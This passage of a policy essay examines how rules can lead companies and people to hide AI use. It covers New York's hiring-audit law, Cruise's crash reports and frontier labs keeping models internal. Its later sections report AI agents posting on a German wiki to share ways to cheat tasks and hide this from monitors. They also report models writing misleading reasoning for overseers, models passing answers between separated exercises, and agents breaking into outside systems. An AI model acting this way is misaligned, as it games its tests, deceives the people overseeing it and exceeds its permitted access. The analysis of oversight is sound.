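Other employers do seem to have concealed results. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the results. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories, although it may have stopped using the tool. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, while auditors said many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that level.

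Employers had a reason to hide even from a rule that requires so little, because publishing a bad audit could give evidence to federal officials or an applicant's lawyer. The maximum fine under Local Law 144 is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a single violation that lasts all year, and a discrimination case could cost far more. New York could have reduced the risk of publishing by keeping audit results out of court, as some states did with environmental audits.

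Researchers could test this explanation, because in 2025 the federal government largely stopped pursuing cases based only on statistical differences between groups. If fear of federal officials kept employers from publishing audits, more employers should have published them since then. If employers mainly feared private lawsuits, which applicants can still bring, the number of published audits should have changed little.

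The city did little to find out what the silent employers were doing. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. The staff also tested how the city's hotline handled complaints about hiring tools, and 75 percent of their calls never reached the department responsible.

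The choice of companies matters more than the number of problems. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from Cornell researchers' and the ACLU's lists of employers known to have published audits. An employer that published an audit could therefore expect officials to read it, while one that published nothing was very unlikely to hear from them.

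The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but its method could hardly have found any. It agreed to examine published audits more carefully and to route complaints properly, but declined to study why so few people complain or to create a process for finding violations nobody has complained about. If it does only what it has promised, publishing an audit will become riskier, while not publishing one will remain almost as safe as before.

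The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees. The study could also produce a better estimate of how many employers use them, provided the researchers question employers that have published nothing.

### Cruise and the October 2023 crash

Cruise, mostly owned by General Motors, needed state permits to carry passengers in San Francisco and had to report crashes. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

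By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, including some of those who briefed officials that day. They played, or tried to play, a video that showed it, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video in several meetings. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. A Cruise employee also telephoned the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. According to the commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023), he said the car had stopped immediately on impact but did not mention what happened next.

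Cruise also left the dragging out of its early written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. NHTSA requires a report within a day of such a crash, including what happened afterwards. Cruise gave the agency the full video on 3 October, but NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that neither that day's report nor the one of 11 October mentioned the dragging. Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November.

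| Authority | What Cruise left out | When it got the full video | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Any mention of the dragging at a meeting on 3 October | 13 October | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | The dragging, in a telephone call on 3 October | 19 October | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA | The dragging, in two written reports | 3 October | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting |
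| Federal prosecutors | (They charged Cruise over its report to NHTSA) | – | $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement |

The commission's penalty was the maximum available, $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024).

Regulators learned of the omission because others had seen the evidence. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials watched the whole video on 3 October without technical trouble, noticed the dragging and asked about it. The Department of Motor Vehicles learned of it from another agency and asked Cruise for the full recording. On 11 October, the department told the Public Utilities Commission that a longer video existed. If only Cruise had had the evidence, its reports might have gone uncorrected for much longer.

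It is less clear how far Cruise meant to deceive anyone. In January 2024 Cruise published a review by a law firm it had hired. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors, examined more than 200,000 documents, and concluded that the evidence didn't establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Cruise had expected the video to make clear what happened without further explanation, and its leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the whole accident.

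Ten months later Cruise accepted responsibility for a more serious charge. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, states that the company provided a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation. The law firm's conclusion rested mainly on the spoken briefings, while the charge concerned a written report, so both could be partly right. But the admission deserves more weight because the firm worked for Cruise and didn't interview the regulators, although companies sometimes accept such charges to avoid a trial.

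The reporting rule was hardly strict, since one more sentence in the report would have satisfied it. But Cruise could lose its permission to operate, and it already had reason to worry because the Department of Motor Vehicles had asked it in August to halve its San Francisco fleet after a collision with a fire engine. A company that depends on official approval has more to fear from an honest account than one that doesn't, so strict rules may have contributed to the concealment. The internal evidence, however, points more to fear of bad publicity, which would have existed without any permit.

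Cruise's silence made little strategic sense, because it had already given NHTSA a video that contradicted its report, and too many people knew the facts for them to stay hidden. Its fines totaled about $2.1 million, but losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Fortune (2024). General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its taxi business in December 2024.

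The law firm called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", which suggests that Cruise would have kept its permits if it had been candid. That isn't certain, because the Department of Motor Vehicles also considered the cars an unreasonable risk to the public. If officials would have suspended the permits anyway, honesty would have spared Cruise only the fines and some damage to its reputation. A shorter suspension for companies that self-report would make honesty more attractive.

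### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Individuals can also get round AI restrictions. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied the effects of the block by comparing the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code.

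Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians searched Google more often for tools to bypass internet blocks, and their use of Tor, a network that disguises users' locations, rose. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that people had quickly found ways around the ban.

The increase in the use of these tools is fairly good evidence of evasion, because it followed a sudden ban and wasn't as large in comparable countries. But the data don't show whether anyone who searched for the tools went on to use ChatGPT, and programmers' output could have recovered because they switched to another AI tool or worked without one. A later paper by the same economists followed more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more during the ban, so the early fall in output may not have affected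 all programmers. Programmers are also better than most people at getting round a block.

The strict order clearly caused this evasion, since nobody needs to disguise their location to use an available service. But the order applied to OpenAI, and Italians who got round the block had no duty to report anything. The authority also learned more about OpenAI. Before restoring the service, the company published more about how it used personal data, gave Europeans a form for objecting, and added an age check. A short ban can therefore push some users out of a regulator's sight while giving the regulator leverage to get information from the provider.

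### Employees who hide their use of AI

Employees who hide their AI use mostly hide it from managers rather than regulators. This still affects oversight, because an employer can declare only the systems it knows about. If a recruiter secretly pastes applications into a chatbot to rank them, her employer may honestly tell an inspector that it uses no AI in hiring.

Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Among employees who used AI at work, 57 percent said they had hidden their use of it and presented AI-generated work as their own. Almost half said they had used AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, for example by putting company information into public tools.

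These answers are self-reported. Some people may not have admitted hiding their AI use even in an anonymous survey, and others may have counted an email they wrote with AI and never thought to mention. The 57 percent includes both people who hid their AI use once and people who hide it every day. AI tools have also improved so much since early 2025 that the share could now be quite different.

The survey gives little reason to blame strict policies for hidden AI use. Only about two in five employees said their workplace had any policy or guidance on generative AI, so many were hiding their use where no rule existed. Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll found another motive in experiments with more than 4,400 people, published in 2025. Participants expected others to think them lazier and less competent if they used AI, and observers did judge AI users more harshly. Some staff would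 therefore keep quiet even if their employer allowed every tool.

A company could test whether its policy leads employees to hide their AI use by relaxing the policy in some randomly chosen offices. It would then compare the AI use that employees in each office declare with network logs of the AI services they visit. The logs would miss employees who use AI on their own phones, as many would in the stricter offices.

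### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the rule required | What stayed hidden | How it came to light | Was strictness the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans police | No live facial recognition; quarterly reports on permitted searches | Live alerts, for two years | A newspaper, then public-records requests | Partly, but police had hidden earlier use before any ban |
| New York employers | Yearly bias audit, published summary, notice to applicants | An unknown number of tools and some finished audits | Researchers' searches and interviews with auditors | Not this law's own demands; employers decided whether it applied and feared lawsuits |
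| Cruise | Permits; a full account of each crash | The dragging of a pedestrian | Other agencies that had seen the video | Perhaps, through fear of losing its permits |
| ChatGPT users in Italy | OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data | Some continued use | Search and network data | Yes, but users had no duty to report |
| Employees | Whatever their employer's policy said, if it had one | AI used for everyday work | An anonymous survey | Unclear; many workplaces had no policy |

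How long something stayed hidden seems to have depended more on outside evidence than on how strict the rule was. California officials discovered Cruise's omission within days because several agencies had access to the same video. The New Orleans police kept their alerts out of official reports for two years under a partial ban, and some New York employers may still be hiding tools under a law that doesn't ban any. Three cases are too few to establish this, but it is consistent with the evidence on tax, where third-party reports matter much more than tax rates.

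No one can tell from the discovered cases how common hidden use is. If ten American police forces secretly used live facial recognition and journalists exposed only the one in New Orleans, the public would know about only that one. The known cases also involve cameras on a public street, company websites and a crash with witnesses, which outsiders can notice more easily than office software.

Scandals also make strict rules look worse than they are, because a journalist can expose a breach only where a rule exists. In a city with no ordinance on facial recognition, police could use the same secret alerts without breaking a local law or omitting anything from a mandatory report. Residents would know just as little, but nobody would count it as concealment. So a list of known breaches would contain mostly places with rules, even if the rules didn't change how much the police hid.

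Lists of scandals also leave out the systems that a rule, or the fear of one, prevented. Chicago and Detroit bought technology similar to New Orleans' but never turned it on, according to Stanley, because officials realised how much public opposition it would face. Researchers found the employer that stopped using automated tools in New York only by writing to it. We therefore can't use scandals to work out how many systems people abandon for each one they hide.

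New York could get a much better estimate by questioning employers at random. Suppose inspectors demanded that 200 randomly chosen employers list their hiring software, then checked the answers against the sellers' customer records. If 50 used a tool that the law covers and only ten of those had published an audit, the city would know that about four in five covered employers were out of its sight. The city might have trouble getting the answers, though. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the department has this power but rarely uses it.

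## Models kept inside frontier AI companies

A New York inspector can ask software vendors which hiring tools an employer uses, but a model that never leaves the company that trained it has no vendor or customers to ask. By late 2026 this was true of some of the most capable models. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sold. An Anthropic mathematician had used one of these models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years.

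Many duties under AI laws begin when a company releases a model. A company that finds those duties burdensome could keep its best models for its own staff without lying to anyone.

### What the law requires of unreleased models

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* compares four laws and proposals as they stood in January 2026 and finds the same three weaknesses in all of them. It is often unclear whether internal use counts as deployment. Companies assess their models at fixed moments, although they may change an internal model every week. And regulators have no independent way to find out which internal models exist.

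California's SB 53 goes further than most by requiring summaries of the risks of internal use. But it leaves key terms such as "extensively" undefined, and the state receives no test data with the summaries. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, adds a register of developers but doesn't list the models they run. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a model's code and weights. But they could enforce the law only after a company released the model, and they would need to know which developer to ask.

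Testing the public version of a model doesn't fully solve this problem, because staff often use a different one. Companies run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let these models write code on company servers or start training runs. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said published safety tests may not reflect how companies use their models. Anthropic has acknowledged that its Claude models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests.

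Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU's AI Act may cover models even if nobody outside the company ever uses them. The Act's text gives this reading some support. It covers systems that a provider puts into service for its "own use", and its research exemption applies only to systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. The preamble exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. But under the same preamble, general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable kind, should always be subject to the relevant duties.

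There are also good arguments against this reading. "Own use" means use in the European Union, so a model that serves only engineers in San Francisco may fall outside the Act. Judges can use a preamble as guidance, but it can't create duties on its own, and no court has ruled on this. Even if Andrš is right, the Commission might not learn much. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers write a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market, but for internal models the main document is a general description of the company's safety procedures.

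The Commission has already had to ask for voluntary access to a model. In May 2026 it welcomed OpenAI's offer to let it examine GPT-5.5, while Anthropic had not yet agreed to provide access to its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). The Commission could not enforce the Act against developers of such models until August.

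### The June withdrawal

Releasing a powerful model can be risky for a company, as the American government's actions in June 2026 showed. Ten days after a presidential order set up a voluntary process for early access, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released the full model in July. A Lawfare article from October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice.

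For 19 days, government action kept two models from their customers. The government lost little information as a result, because officials already knew about both models. The greater danger is that developers could conclude that a strong model prompts government action only once it is on sale. Export controls restrict transfers to foreigners, so they give officials much less say over what a company's American staff do with a model in the company's own offices.

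OpenAI doesn't seem to have drawn that conclusion by September, when it released GPT-6 Astra and publicly rated it "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level on its own scale. A company that wanted to avoid the government's attention would have kept the model in-house or described it more modestly.

### Why companies hold models back

More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the newest models. The models had become hard to contain in tests, and some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. The companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only or to stop training new ones.

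These sources are anonymous, but Anthropic's public actions fit what they said. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that at the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse. It also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest.

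Companies may also have other reasons to keep models internal. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap between internal and public models to widen even without new rules. Releasing a model takes a lot of work, including building classifiers, arranging secure access through cloud companies, and training the model for tasks such as slide design that its developer's researchers don't need. This work slows the research that might win the race to superintelligence, and winning would be worth far more than a few extra months of sales. Patel also thinks companies may fear a harsh government reaction if each release puts more people out of work. This last reason is partly regulatory, although it concerns rules that don't exist yet.

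What a company does with a model while it holds it back offers some evidence of its motive.

| Main reason for holding the model back | What the company would do meanwhile | What would bring the release forward |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding regulators | Use the model freely in-house, and perhaps sell it where no approval is needed | Faster or lighter approval |
| Safety | Restrict its own use as well, if the danger exists in-house | Better safeguards |
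| Cost | Sell a smaller, cheaper version | Cheaper computing power |
| Competition | Use the model heavily for research | A rival's release of an equally good model |

Safety explains much of why frontier AI companies keep models internal. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security, and Anthropic moved its most sensitive models onto restricted computers. But Anthropic plans to wait only 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, which is also consistent with wanting to stay ahead of competitors.

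Patel considers it incoherent to call a model too dangerous for the public and then let it help build its successor. This argument is convincing if the worry is that the model will deceive its users or escape their control, but less so if the worry is that a stranger will use it to make a biological weapon, since the company's own engineers are much less likely to try.

Dates would provide better evidence than motives. If regulators knew when each model finished training, when staff began to use it and when it went on sale, they could check whether the time spent in-house grew after June 2026. No law requires companies to publish these dates. Regulators would also need a comparison, because the time in-house might have grown anyway. They could compare models that the National Security Agency designates as "covered" under the president's order with slightly weaker ones that it does not. If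 companies held back only the covered models for longer, the order would be the most likely cause.

### When avoiding approval is worth the lost sales

Keeping a model in-house is an expensive way to avoid an approval process. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $100 million a week. A withdrawal like the one in June would cost about $270 million. If the developer sees a one-in-four chance of a withdrawal, its expected loss from releasing the model is $68 million, less than a week's earnings. A compulsory 30-day review would cost about $430 million, but keeping the model off the market for a year to avoid it would cost $5.2 billion.

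The rule could still change the decision of a company that was nearly indifferent between selling its model and keeping it. Suppose that keeping the model away from rivals for a year would give the developer a research lead worth $5 billion. Without a review, selling would be worth $200 million more than keeping the model. With the review, selling is worth $230 million less, so the developer keeps it. If Patel is right that research leads are becoming more valuable than sales, more companies will be nearly indifferent, and modest release rules will have a larger effect on what regulators can see.

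A company that keeps a model internal usually hasn't broken a rule, so it doesn't have to consider a fine for concealment when deciding whether to release the model. But it may have a duty to report incidents.

### What OpenAI knew about the German wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents began using DseWiki, a largely dormant German website for programmers, as a message board. They made more than 15,000 edits, sharing ways to cheat on the tasks OpenAI had set them and to hide this from human monitors. OpenAI did not disclose the incident publicly until after Reuters reported it in September.

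| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents begin posting on the wiki |
| 22 June | Their activity stops, apart from a final burst on 1–2 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI discovers that other agents have broken into Hugging Face |
| Late August | Outside researchers find the posts |
| 4 September | Reuters reports the incident |
| 5 September | OpenAI confirms it |
| 7 September | The European Commission says it has received a report from OpenAI |

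It is uncertain when OpenAI learned of the incident. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter cite two people who said that officials had learned of it weeks before the story appeared. Someone at the company may have known much earlier, because the agents stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI opened the site. The programmer Willison presumes that OpenAI shut them down on 22 June, more than ten weeks before the public heard of them. Nolan (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed the incident without saying when it had learned of it.

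Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look into such behaviour more widely, but that colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It also pointed out that the wiki incident was unrelated to Hugging Face and so didn't belong in its report on that breach. That explains the omission from the report, but not why OpenAI published nothing about the incident elsewhere.

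After the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan wrote to OpenAI to ask whether there had been similar cases, and Ryan said the company refused to answer. A later letter from Casar's office listed questions that remained open, such as how often models had reached the internet without permission, but said OpenAI had acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May" in a footnote to its reply.

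Two outsiders found the posts without the company's help. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised AI agents. The accounts on the wiki posted faster than people can type and concentrated on the kind of technical questions used to test AI models. About half had names suggesting a link with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Within days, researchers had found traces of agents on 12 more websites, according to Fortune (2026).

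### Which reporting duties applied

No American law clearly required OpenAI to report the wiki incident. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover it. SB 53 requires developers to report a model's use of deceptive techniques to evade their monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents discussed how to evade monitoring, but the company could reasonably have said that cheating on a test through an obscure website didn't show such a risk.

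Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires a company whose model poses systemic risk to report any serious incident to the AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice that OpenAI signed adds deadlines in days. But those deadlines apply to security breaches and serious harm, and agents filling a wiki with messages don't clearly fit either category, as Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The Commission has said that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That assurance should make companies more willing to report doubtful cases.

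OpenAI did file a report with the Commission, but a spokesperson refused to say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* calls the timing "the whole question". If the report arrived in July, a binding duty gave European officials information that Congress couldn't get by asking. If it arrived after 4 September, Reuters had already published that information. The Commission could settle this by publishing the filing date.

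The episode is weak evidence that strict rules cause concealment. OpenAI kept quiet where the law required little, while it was already dealing with the fallout from Hugging Face. It probably feared bad publicity more than any regulator, as Cruise seems to have done in 2023. The silence would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had feared that disclosure would lead the government to block its next release. The June withdrawal made that fear reasonable, but no published evidence shows that the fear influenced OpenAI's decision.

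### OpenAI's new deadlines

On 16 September OpenAI announced a procedure for disclosing such incidents, which Fried and Sabin (2026) describe in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee may report a suspected case to the safety teams. OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready to disclose, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those that involve other organisations, will take longer. Employees who want to disclose an incident but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

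The wiki belonged to someone else, so a similar incident could easily count as complex, and complex cases have no fixed deadline. OpenAI decides which cases are complex, and it can also delay details for legal or security reasons. Outsiders would find it hard to tell if OpenAI missed its own deadlines, because only OpenAI knows when it discovered an incident.

Still, OpenAI disclosed six other incidents in the announcement, going back to the previous October. In one, models had used an internal software store to pass each other answers between training exercises that OpenAI meant to keep separate. Von Arx and Byrd could not have found those messages by searching the internet.

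### The alleged breaches of SB 53

SB 53 lets developers write their own safety framework and penalises them if they don't follow it. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, OpenAI promises to assess each new model for four dangers (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to assign it one of three risk tiers for each. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project found no such tiers in the safety documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times.

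OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. That answers part of the complaint, since OpenAI did publish tests for cyberattacks. But the Midas Project points out that the older policy has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the wiki and Hugging Face incidents had made most urgent.

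The Midas Project had made a similar allegation in February about a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. That dispute was about when OpenAI's policy required extra safeguards against cyberattacks. OpenAI said they were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. Fortune reported that OpenAI conceded its wording was "ambiguous". A company that interprets its own rule in its own favour is doing something close to reclassification.

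Only California's Attorney General can take these allegations to court. If he won on all three, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. A successful case might improve OpenAI's compliance but lead other developers to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to violate. The Legislature could prevent that by specifying which dangers every framework must cover and what developers must publish about each.

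The Midas Project made its case using only public documents. The summaries of internal use are confidential, so nobody outside the government can check them in the same way, and a missing or misleading summary would probably go unnoticed unless an official or an employee spotted it.

### Who could expose a hidden incident

Fines are a small factor in a developer's decision whether to report an incident. Suppose disclosure would cost the company $50 million in lost customers and delayed training, while being caught hiding the incident would cost $120 million. If hiding it costs almost nothing otherwise, the company hides it when it thinks the chance of exposure is below about 42 percent. Adding SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million lowers that threshold by less than one percentage point.

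The chance of exposure depends on several groups that the company can't easily silence:

- **Employees.** If 100 people know of an incident and each has a 0.5 percent chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one does is 39 percent. If only ten know, it is 5 percent.
- **Suppliers.** A cloud company can see how much computing power a customer uses and may notice strange traffic, but it rarely knows what the customer's models are doing. It also wants to keep the customer.
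- **Customers and victims.** Customers can't see an internal model, but the targets of an attack can. Hugging Face disclosed in July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, before the public knew whose agent it was.
- **Outside researchers.** They can find whatever agents leave on the open internet, and nothing else.

In the example, a company with 100 informed employees would hide the incident if it could be exposed only by one of them. If the agents have also left posts online that researchers have a 20 percent chance of finding, the chance of exposure rises to about 52 percent, and the company would disclose. If only ten people knew, the chance would be about 24 percent even with the posts, and the company would hide the incident. The real figures are unknown, and employees who see a colleague speak out may become bolder or more frightened.

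OpenAI said nothing about the wiki for weeks or months, until employees and researchers independently disclosed it. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked how the company could have overlooked nearly 20,000 messages. If OpenAI did overlook them, no reporting duty would have helped in the first weeks.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to place outside evaluators inside every frontier AI company. They would have the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes station in banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for a law and had begun working with evaluators by November.

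Embedded evaluators would close much of the gap in oversight between internal and public models, because a company couldn't avoid them by holding a model back. Their main weakness is that a company can send them away if it let them in voluntarily. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that research groups depend on AI companies for access, so they have to consider how closely they can scrutinize those companies without losing it.

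The review of the Hugging Face breach illustrates his point. OpenAI brought in two researchers from the non-profit METR and one from Redwood Research, but set the terms itself. They could examine only about a week of activity and spent a few days at the company's offices. Their review left out a separate breach of OpenAI's own systems that continued after that week. Wider access also won't help much if the evaluators can't understand what they see, and Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to read the agents' records "super, super unreliable".

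The Gujarat audits became much more accurate once factories no longer chose and paid their own auditors. A law could similarly have the government choose and pay AI evaluators, forbid companies to dismiss them, and require them to report incidents directly to a regulator. Banks accept such supervisors because they can't do business without a licence, but an AI company doesn't need a licence to use a model in-house.

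### A waiting period before internal use

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems build better AI systems. It suggests a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (Reuters, 2026) connects the difference with pressure from investors. During the wait, staff may still use the model for safety and security work.

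Critics think the proposal would achieve little. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) add the rule to an existing model of AI progress and find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day offer severely inadequate.

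What happens during the delay matters more for oversight than how long it lasts. Sixty days might be enough for evaluators to test a model before it starts writing the code and training data for its successor. But the wait helps regulators only if they know it has begun, and a company could train one model continuously and insist that no single version was new enough to trigger it. A legal waiting period would also put companies that admit to internal use at a disadvantage, giving them a reason to hide it that today's release rules don't.

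Amodei's other proposals would partly deal with this. As Parekh summarises them, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and testers could block internal training as well as releases. A company would then gain nothing by keeping a model in-house to avoid the tests. But it would have more reason to hide the model's existence, and the law would depend on evaluators, cloud records and employees to prevent that.

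### Release before internal use

Patel would also require a model to be available to the public for at least 90 days before the company could use it to build a successor. Outsiders would not see the newest model during the waiting period in Amodei's plan, whereas under Patel's, millions of users would try it and independent researchers could publish what they found. A company that held a model back would also be unable to use it for research.

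This reverses the incentive that release rules create, but it could lead companies to release models they can't make safe. Patel answers that they should take as long as they need to build safeguards, and that a company whose monitoring is too weak for a public release shouldn't trust the model with research either. He would also allow the public version to refuse to help with advanced AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use it for that purpose.

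That concession weakens the plan as oversight. The public would test a version with safeguards, while the company's staff used one that had no safeguards and could access the company's servers. Many faults would probably appear in both versions, but public users couldn't discover how a model behaves when it can launch its own training runs. A company might also technically comply with the rule by releasing a model at a price hardly anyone would pay.

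Patel's rule would also make government approval more burdensome for developers. If officials took 30 days to review a model before its release, the company would have to wait 120 days to use the model for research, and would be more tempted to use it secretly.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

All three proposals work better if employees report companies that cheat. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff raise AI safety concerns internally, but a regulator hears of them only if someone passes them on. SB 53 protects just a small group of safety staff, and the RAISE Act had no whistleblower protections when *Internal Deployment Gaps* examined it.

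Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that financial rewards encourage employees to report wrongdoing. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies for *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. In industries without such rewards, employees exposed 14 percent. Health care may differ in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. Of the employees whose names became known, 82 percent said that they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had lost responsibilities.

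The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. A 30 percent share of the largest fine for a single violation of SB 53 would be $300,000. An engineer at a frontier AI company could lose more than that in shares and future pay by reporting a violation. The AI Act allows much larger fines, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models, but whistleblowers don't receive a share under it. A legislature could instead set a fixed reward that doesn't depend on the fine.

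Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, which gives its employees another way to report incidents. If a listed company misled investors by concealing a serious incident, an employee who reported it to the Securities and Exchange Commission could qualify for a reward under existing law. This option wouldn't cover an incident that mattered to public safety but not to the share price.

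Rewards can also lead companies to restrict information. In the earlier example, cutting the number of informed employees from 100 to 10 reduced the chance of a leak from 39 to 5 percent. If a company restricted information about safety problems in this way, the engineers best able to fix a fault might never hear of it.

| Remedy | What outsiders would learn | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|
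| Embedded evaluators | How the company trains and uses its models, and what goes wrong | Restrict their access, or end it if no law prevents that |
| Waiting period | When a new model is ready, if the company has to report it | Deny that the model is new |
| Release before internal use | How the public version behaves | Use a different version in-house |
| Whistleblower rewards | What employees know | Tell fewer employees |

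### Companies that ask for stricter rules

Some developers want more regulation. OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, it asked the state to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for federal regulation the following month.

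OpenAI had a commercial reason to ask. It said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A law requiring such safeguards of everyone adds little to the costs of a company that already has them, and it removes the advantage of competitors that don't. One technology executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that smaller rivals might not be able to afford them. The request may also have been sincere, since a company can believe a safeguard is necessary and still not want to be the only one paying for it.

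A company that supports a reporting rule may not volunteer information before the rule exists. OpenAI made its request on 21 August. If Reuters' sources are right, some OpenAI officials probably already knew about the wiki by then and hadn't told the public. A law that applied to every developer would have made that disclosure less damaging to OpenAI, because customers and investors would have seen its competitors' incidents too.
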